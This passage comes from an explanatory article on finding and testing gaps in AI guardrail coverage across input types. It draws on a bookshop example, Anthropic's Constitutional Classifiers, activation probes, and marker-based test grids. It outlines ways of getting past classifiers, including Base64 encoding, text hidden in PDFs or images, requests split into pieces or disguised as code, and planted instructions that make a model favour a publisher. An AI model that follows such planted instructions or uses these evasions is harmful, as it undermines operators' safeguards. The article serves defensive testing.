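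Converting a customer's input loses detail. The question "What does aGVsbG8= mean?" would become "What does hello mean?" A model that receives only a transcript can't tell that a child is speaking. The shop could use machine translation to convert a Yoruba message, but the model would then respond to the translation, including any mistakes in it.

### Rebuilding files and images

Some customers need the document itself, with its layout and pictures. MITRE's catalogue of computer defences includes *Content Rebuild*, which takes a file apart and rebuilds it to the format's specification, leaving out components that nothing in the file refers to. Vendors call this content disarm and reconstruction, and their products usually also remove scripts and other active parts. According to Glasswall, which sells such a product, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends converting complex formats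 into simple ones that software can verify.

Security teams designed file rebuilding to deal with malicious code, and it works only partly against prompt injection. White text on a white page isn't active content, and the page refers to it, so a rebuilder that follows the PDF specification could reproduce a planted instruction perfectly. To remove the instruction, the shop would have to turn each page into a picture and forward only the pictures, or run text recognition on them and forward the result. Either way, readers lose working links, form fields and closed comments. Rebuilding also breaks digital signatures, which cover the original bytes, and a spreadsheet without its macros may no longer work.

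The rebuilder also gives attackers a new target. Everfox, another vendor, notes that an attacker might exploit a flaw in how a checker handles invalid PDF data. Operators can reduce this risk by accepting fewer formats. GCSB's *Content Filtering*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, requires agencies that handle classified material to transfer only the file types their work needs.

The gateway can read a photo's pixels, resize the picture and save it as a new file. This removes data hidden after the end of the image and metadata such as the location where it was taken. It may also disrupt small changes to the pixels, though JPEG compression did little to stop the attack that makes guard models flag harmless images. Any legible written instruction remains, so the image still needs a check. Resizing may also make small print in a customer's photo of a page unreadable to the model.

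### Checking the answer instead

An output classifier checks what the model produces, so the form of the request matters less. Whether the bookshop's forbidden question arrives as typed text, a photo or a voice note, a model that complies will probably answer with an English sentence about how the novel ends, which a text classifier can read.

However, the customer can ask for the answer in Base64, which creates a coverage gap in the output too. The encrypted-prompt attack on Gemini worked this way. The output check also has to cover the arguments of tool calls, since a model that emails the ending to someone may reply only "Done." Even then, the check can miss harmful output that looks like ordinary help, such as recommendations that favour one publisher because of a planted instruction.

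Responses can also be hard to judge without context. "Yes" is a harmless answer to most questions, but it gives away the ending if the customer asked "Is the butler guilty?" In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, their multimodal guard model averaged 86.4% on detecting harmful prompts and 72.9% on detecting harmful responses. Prompts and responses were tested differently, so the gap doesn't prove that responses are harder to check, but it is a reason not to assume they are easier.

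### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most extensive public tests of this approach come from Anthropic, which uses it against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should permit and restrict. A language model wrote training examples from the list, and software then translated them, paraphrased them and applied known jailbreak techniques to create variations. The researchers trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

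They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

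The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. The researchers then built a milder version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically, with attacks that used disguises it had not been trained on. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. So the long human test and the low refusal rate come from different versions. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

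Participants also tried encodings and text in images, but the paper doesn't break the results down by input type, so an operator can't tell from it how well the classifiers handle a photo. The tests covered only a chatbot, not an agent with tools.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which was prompted by two weaknesses in the first generation. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, for example across a program's functions, and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. These tricks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the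 model's capability less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. It would have a chance with "Yes" in the butler example. This took 50% more computing, so they put a cheap classifier in front to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activity. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges the final score is:

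final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
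| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

Computing overhead clearly fell, and Anthropic puts the final system's at roughly 1% of the model's own computing. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious vulnerabilities are so small and the systems protected different models. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Still, all three newer designs did better than the first.

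An average refusal rate can hide heavy refusals in one field. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. A retrained classifier later cut these blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new cybersecurity classifier stopped a known jailbreak in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", meaning that the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

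### Classifiers that use the model's internal activity

As a model processes a message, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model already does most of the computation when it produces the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

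Probes could improve coverage because they work after the model has interpreted the input. The model's interpretation of a photo or a voice note is somewhere in its activations, so in principle S, the content the guardrail can judge, would grow along with M, the content the model can understand. This depends on the model representing a harmful request in much the same way whether it arrives in English, in Zulu or as a picture.

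Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested this idea. Their system shares its name with the guard model family that accepts any mix of modalities, but it is a different design. They first looked for the layer where translations of the same sentence have the most similar activations, compared with unrelated sentences:

U-Score = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated pairs

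In Llama 3.3 70B, the score for ordinary languages peaked at layer 57. For ciphers it was much lower, which suggests that the model often failed to recover their meaning. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the best layer's activations. These are its accuracy figures, with those of PolyGuard, a separate multilingual guard, for comparison:

| Input | OMNIGUARD | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
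| High-resource languages | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Low-resource languages | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| 20 ciphers and encodings | 73.1% | 21.3% |
| Images, many with text | 88.3% | – |
| Speech | 93.1% | – |

On a standard set of prompts, the classifier took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard. Several test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The classifier scored 77% and 75% on two translated sets that also include harmless text, where flagging nothing would score about 50%. The image classifier's harmless training examples all came from one collection, so it may partly have learned to recognise that collection.

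It also caught only 0.4% of images containing a harmful prompt written in Base64. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss content the underlying model doesn't understand, but such content is outside the coverage gap anyway.

### Languages and modalities absent from training

The classifier carried over to new languages. Trained on about half of the 73 languages and ciphers, it scored 81.9% on the rest, while a version of PolyGuard retrained on the same half scored 75.1%. Other probes have been less consistent. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained an English-only probe on ten languages, with 6,000 examples in each, and tested it on four smaller models. Results improved on only one of the four models, and the average did not improve.

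OMNIGUARD's results don't show whether it would work on new modalities, because its image classifier was trained on images and its audio classifier on speech, each attached to a different model. Some evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's activations to make it refuse, instead of detecting harm. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found the activation pattern that goes with refusing harmful text, then added it while models processed images. The models refused more of the unsafe images, but adding the pattern at one layer of Gemma 3 also made the model reject 96.4% of safe requests. *SafeNexus* (2026) strengthened safety-related parts of models using text, images and audio, and this also reduced successful attacks that used video.

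Some of what a model learns about harm in text applies to other modalities, but the signal may be too weak to trigger refusal by itself. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmful text reliably activated the computations behind refusal, while risky combinations of image and text often didn't. A probe trained only on text could miss the same combinations.

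*Modal Aphasia* (2025) shows a clearer failure, on the output side. The researchers taught an image-generating model to link the phrase "secondary balance units" with pictures of feet, then trained it in text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. Requests using the rare phrase still got past this safeguard. An operator who adds a modality should therefore train and test the probe on it.

Changing the model can also make a probe less accurate. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) moved probes from finished chat models to the earlier versions they came from. The chance that a probe scored a random harmful example above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.94 to 0.72 for Mistral and from 1.00 to 0.70 for Llama. If the bookshop's supplier swaps in a better model, M grows and the old probe may stop working at the same time.

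The shop couldn't fit a new probe itself, because commercial suppliers rarely give customers access to activations. The supplier would have to run the probe and would choose the policy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that enforces one fixed policy on one model.

The timing of the probe also matters. The probes in Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) monitor only inputs, so they would presumably miss an instruction that the model later decrypts with a tool. Anthropic's final system keeps checking as the model writes, so it may catch the instruction after decryption.

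### Limiting what the model can do

If unchecked content reaches the model, the operator can still limit the damage. The bookshop could mark a conversation as soon as an unchecked photo enters it. From then on, the gateway would apply the same restrictions as in the reduced service for outages, regardless of the model's output. The gateway has to enforce these restrictions because a planted instruction could cause the model to ignore a rule that existed only in its prompt.

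The mark should also carry over to anything the model saves. If the model writes a note to its long-term memory after reading the photo, the note could bring a planted instruction into a later conversation that otherwise contains nothing suspicious.

Anthropic already limits capability in a similar way: when a classifier flags a biology question sent to Fable 5, the question goes to Opus 5, a model that can give less help with dangerous work. An operator could do the same with unchecked content, though a weaker model may be easier to fool with a planted instruction.

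The shop could ask a person to approve each action that is hard to undo. The approval screen should show the exact action, such as the full text of an email and its recipient, because the model's summary might be wrong or manipulated. People who approve fifty harmless emails a day will probably stop reading them, so this works best for rare actions.

Another option is to split the job between two models. One model with no tools reads the publisher's catalogue and fills in a form with each book's title, author and price. The main model receives only the form. A price field that accepts only numbers can't carry an instruction to favour one publisher's books, but a title is free text and could carry one, so the shop would have to check each title against its own list of books. The first model could also leave out every book from a rival publisher, and the form would still look normal.

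## Testing which input types are covered

It is often unclear from the documentation which inputs a guardrail reads, so the operator has to test it. The test messages don't have to be harmful. EICAR, a research body, compares testing antivirus software with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Its *Download Anti Malware Testfile* describes a safe test file that it publishes and that antivirus users have had since the early 1990s. The file contains 68 characters that do no damage, but most antivirus products report it as if it were a virus.

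EICAR also supplies the file inside a ZIP archive, and inside a ZIP within a ZIP, so users can check how many layers their scanner opens. AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus testing, offers it in several compression formats. An AI operator can run a similar test with a test marker, a harmless string that the guardrail is set to block.

AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) warns that the EICAR test file shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake", not that it is configured properly or detects any real virus. Likewise, a guardrail that blocks a marker in a PDF has read that part of the PDF but might still misjudge a harmful request there. If it misses the marker, the operator has probably found content the guardrail can't judge at all.

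### Sending a marker through every route

The bookshop could run the test like this:

1. List every content type, route and size that the system might accept, including types that it is supposed to refuse.
2. Choose a marker and set the guardrail to block it.
3. Replace the model with a stand-in, a small program that records whatever it receives and returns a fixed reply.
4. Send the marker as ordinary typed text and confirm that the guardrail blocks it.
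5. Send the marker in every combination of type, route and size, along with an identical message that doesn't contain it.
6. Record each result as blocked, allowed or not examined, and note whether the content reached the stand-in.

The marker should be easy to recognise in every form. "Violet teapot harbour" is better than a string of random letters, because speech recognition can transcribe it and customers are unlikely to say it by chance. It should go at the end of each file, since size limits usually cut off the end.

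Step 4 catches mistakes in the test itself. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues describe a fault that made a guard seem to block nothing when it blocked almost everything. The guard put two line breaks before its verdict, but their software looked for the verdict in the position of the first line break.

The message without the marker shows why the gateway stopped the one with it. If the gateway stops a voice note with the marker but forwards one without it, the guardrail evidently read the recording. If it stops both, it probably refuses all voice notes. That also closes the gap, but it doesn't show that the shop's guardrail can process speech.

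### A grid of 96 combinations

Suppose the shop tests eight types, four routes and three sizes: small, just under the guardrail's documented limit, and just over it. That makes 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 cells. This table shows invented results for the 32 small-size cells, 19 of which the shop has filled in. Bold means the marker reached the stand-in, and a dash means the shop hasn't run the test yet.

| Type | Chat | Streamed chat | File upload | Tool result |
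|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | blocked | blocked | blocked | **not examined** |
| Base64 text | **allowed** | **allowed** | – | **not examined** |
| Photo | **not examined** | **not examined** | **not examined** | – |
| PDF with text | blocked | – | **not examined** | – |
| Scanned PDF | **allowed** | – | **not examined** | – |
| Word document | blocked | – | – | – |
| Voice note | not examined, refused | not examined, refused | – | – |
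| ZIP archive | not examined, refused | – | not examined, refused | – |

In ten of the 19 completed tests, the marker reached the stand-in. Even plain text got through when it arrived as a tool result. The guardrail returned "allowed" for the scanned PDF, perhaps because it extracted no text and the empty string passed its checks. This is visible in the stand-in's record but would not have been visible in the shop's ordinary logs.

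To find out which of the ten are coverage gaps, the shop can turn the guardrail off in a test environment and ask the real model to repeat the marker. If the model can't, the content is harmless for now, but the shop should repeat that test when it changes models.

A ninth type would add 12 cells, so the shop will probably want a script to run the tests. The script should try combinations that the documentation rules out, because some services accept files they don't list. It should also send each attachment with and without a typed sentence, since some gateways extract different content in the two cases.

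### When a marker tests the wrong filter

Operators often enter a marker as a blocked word, but the word filter and the harm classifier may not receive the same text. In AWS's example, the word filter still evaluates unwrapped text. The shop should therefore repeat the test with a harmless question that the classifier is supposed to block, such as "How does the new novel end?"

Bedrock also reports less about word filters than about denied topics. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes an interface that runs a guardrail without calling a model. By default, the interface returns only what the guardrail detected, but an operator can ask for results that include non-detections. This option covers denied topics but not word filters, so when a marker goes undetected, the results don't show whether the word filter ran. This is another reason to use the forbidden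 question.

According to AWS's *apply_guardrail*, the interface accepts text and PNG or JPEG images, so it can't test a PDF or a voice note. It also bypasses the shop's gateway, so it doesn't test extraction or routing. If the guardrail blocks a photo in this test but misses it in the full system, the fault is probably in the gateway.

The shop's test script also has to check more than the stop reason. According to AWS, Bedrock returns `guardrail_intervened` both when it blocks a message and when it masks personal data and lets the message continue. A script that checks only this field would record a masked message as blocked. The detailed trace distinguishes the two, but it contains the unmasked data, so AWS advises against logging it with ordinary responses.

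### What zero misses proves

One trial per cell is often enough to find a routing fault, because a gateway that drops photos will normally drop all of them. A classifier that reads photos makes occasional mistakes, so one successful block is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

Suppose the guardrail misses a proportion p of a certain kind of input. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is:

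(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3 / n

With no misses in 300 trials, the shop can be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean 100 misses among 10,000 marked photos. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

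The bound applies only to the kinds of input in the test. Testing 300 clear photos of printed English doesn't measure the miss rate for handwriting, PDFs or Yoruba. If the shop spread the 300 trials equally over ten types, each type would have only 30, enough to support a miss rate below about 10%. Running 300 trials in each of the 96 cells would take 28,800 messages, so it makes sense to run one trial per cell first and save the larger tests for cells where software has to interpret an image or a recording.

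The trials must also be independent. If a guardrail always returns the same result for the same photo, sending that photo 300 times counts as only one trial. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. Someone who finds one photo that gets through can keep sending it, so a low average miss rate offers limited protection against a determined attacker.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part. A guardrail test needs a similar check that the test software would have detected a miss. If the software counted the model's own refusals as blocks, it could report zero misses for a guardrail that never ran.

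### Whose refusals are they?

The stand-in prevents that mistake because it never refuses anything. The bookshop's system prompt probably includes an instruction not to reveal endings, so a real model could refuse to answer the forbidden question even if the photo containing it had got past the guardrail.

The separate counts of blocks and refusals in *0%, 45%, or 99%* show how much this affects reported results. In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard in front of two openly available models that read images, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. A separate AI model judged which of the responses that got past the guardrail were refusals. The guardrail's share is:

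share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

The share depended almost entirely on what text the guardrail received:

| What the guardrail received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The request in disguise, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
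| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The disguises rewrote each request as a programming exercise or as formal logic. The third condition, in which the guardrail received the original request, can't happen in a working system because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the original. It can happen in an evaluation if the test software gives the guardrail the wrong field. Receiving the original made the defence look far better, with harmful answers falling to 1%, compared with 25 to 48% when the guardrail received the disguised text.

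In the image condition, counting total refusals can make two very different guardrails look similar. With InternVL3 as the model, the system refused all 100 requests when the guardrail accepted images and 91 when it was text-only. The guardrail that accepted images blocked 99 of the requests itself, but the text-only one blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model.

Zhang and colleagues planned this analysis after collecting the first data, which can lead researchers to find patterns that don't hold up. They therefore wrote down their predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of conditions, and the predictions held. But the three-way comparison covers only one guardrail and two fairly small models, so the shares could easily differ in other systems.

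The share also doesn't measure how much harm a guardrail prevents. In one test with Pixtral, the guardrail blocked 28 disguised requests, but harmful answers fell by only 16, from 60 to 44. The model would presumably have refused or failed to answer many of the other blocked requests anyway. To find out what the guardrail adds, an operator should also run the same requests with it turned off.

A guardrail's operator can easily tell its refusals from the model's by giving it a distinctive refusal message. An outsider has to infer the source. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Hackett and Garraghan did this from status codes, response times and wording, with an average F1 of 0.98, but only after probing each system.

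### Monitoring live traffic

A single test can't catch later failures, so the shop can also send the marker through each live route every hour and raise an alarm if it gets through. Staff shouldn't set the alarm system to ignore every message that contains the marker, because an attacker who learned it could add it to an attack to avoid raising an alarm. AMTSO describes a similar problem in antivirus products, many of which mistook a worm for the harmless EICAR test file because it began with the EICAR string.

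The shop should also count ordinary messages by type, route and result. A sudden rise in "not examined" results might mean that an update broke the PDF reader, or that customers have started sending a new kind of file. But the guardrail's records can't include content that never reached it, and some gateways record nothing about unscanned uploads. Comparing the number of attachments the application received with the number the guardrail examined would show how many went unexamined.

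Amazon Bedrock supplies part of this count. Its trace reports how many characters of text the guardrail evaluated ("guarded") and the total. AWS's documented example shows 39 guarded characters out of 72:

39 / 72 ≈ 54%

The numbers match an example elsewhere on the same page. The request "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." has 39 characters, and the developer's instruction "Only answer with a list of songs." has the other 33. The developer wrapped only the request for checking, so 54% is correct, and the guardrail blocked the message. A low figure is a reason to investigate, but it is a fault only if the developer meant to check more of the text.

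A coverage figure of 100% can be misleading. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* describes a report with one part for text characters and one for images, but no field for documents, audio or video. If a customer types "Can you answer this?" and attaches a PDF, the trace could show 20 of 20 characters guarded, unless Bedrock also counts the text inside the PDF, which the reference doesn't specify.

The image count has a similar weakness. AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* defines it as the number of whole images guarded out of the number in the request. A photographed page would presumably count as fully guarded even though the filter processes only the first 100 words. Text in Base64 would count too, whether or not any filter could interpret it. The count can help find content that the guardrail skipped, but it doesn't measure whether the filters could interpret the content they checked.

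### When to test again

Four kinds of change should trigger a new test:

| Change | Why the gap might change | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or model version | the model may read more | types that the old model couldn't read |
| A new content type or route | the system forwards more | a new row or column of the grid |
| A new parser or gateway version | the guardrail may receive different text | every file type, on every route |
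| A new guardrail version or setting | the guardrail may read more or less | the whole grid, with harmless messages |

Changing the model can also disrupt a guardrail probe, which reads the model's internal activity. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes that stay the same while the model changes. On realistic traffic, rescaling the probe's scores overshot the target by about 5 to 10 times, while adjusting the threshold brought the probe back to roughly the intended level. So an operator who recalibrates a probe after an update also has to test the repair.

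New content types deserve particular suspicion. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ying's group, which found GPT-4o much safer on text than its predecessor, but also found that its new audio input gave attackers a way in that text and images had not. Zhang and colleagues point out that a separate guardrail is more exposed, because its coverage doesn't improve unless somebody extends it.

A new way of calling a guardrail counts as a new route even if the filters are familiar. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns a score for each check and leaves the application to act on it. If a company switched to this interface without writing code to block high scores, the guardrail would still score content but would not block any of it.

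Improvements to a guardrail need testing too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (June 2025) introduced a Standard tier that supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better. An operator who moved to it would have reason to retest messages in other languages and check whether more harmless messages were blocked. Promptfoo advises running the same set of labelled messages after every change to a Model Armor template and recording the template's version with each result.

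Suppliers can change a hosted model or guardrail without telling anyone, so the shop should also repeat the grid on a schedule. Small shifts in the results may be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated measurements under the same conditions, the rates of harmful answers differed by up to about 10 percentage points. But if the guardrail stops blocking a plain-text marker, the shop should find out why immediately.

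### What public benchmarks leave out

Published benchmarks can help an operator choose a guardrail, but they don't show what happens in the operator's own system. These benchmarks usually give the guard model each input directly, so they can't detect a gateway that drops photos, a route with no guardrail check, or a size limit that cuts off the last page of a document.

Some benchmarks score a guardrail and a model together, as *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) does with high-risk medical questions. The combined score is what matters to a patient, but it can't be applied to a different model. In this benchmark, OpenAI's moderation endpoint blocked only 46% of the harmful questions, with almost no false alarms. According to the paper, adding a guardrail can even lower some scores because it replaces a careful explanation from the model with a standard refusal.

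Other benchmarks make it easy to give the guardrail the wrong text. Zhang and colleagues examined the released code of several evaluation projects and found that one widely used benchmark of attacks hidden in images stores the plain request beside the disguised text, without marking which is which. They found no published result inflated by this error. In their own tests, however, using the wrong text made one defence seem to cut harmful answers by 63 percentage points, when its real effect was 3 points and not statistically significant.

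A benchmark of harmful requests also needs harmless ones from similar users. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the guardrail that accepts images blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests sent as images, but 81 of 100 harmless requests that researchers had chosen because they sound dangerous. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on who is asking. The bookshop would get a better estimate from a few hundred of its own customers' photos, especially if it sells many crime novels, since their titles can sound dangerous.
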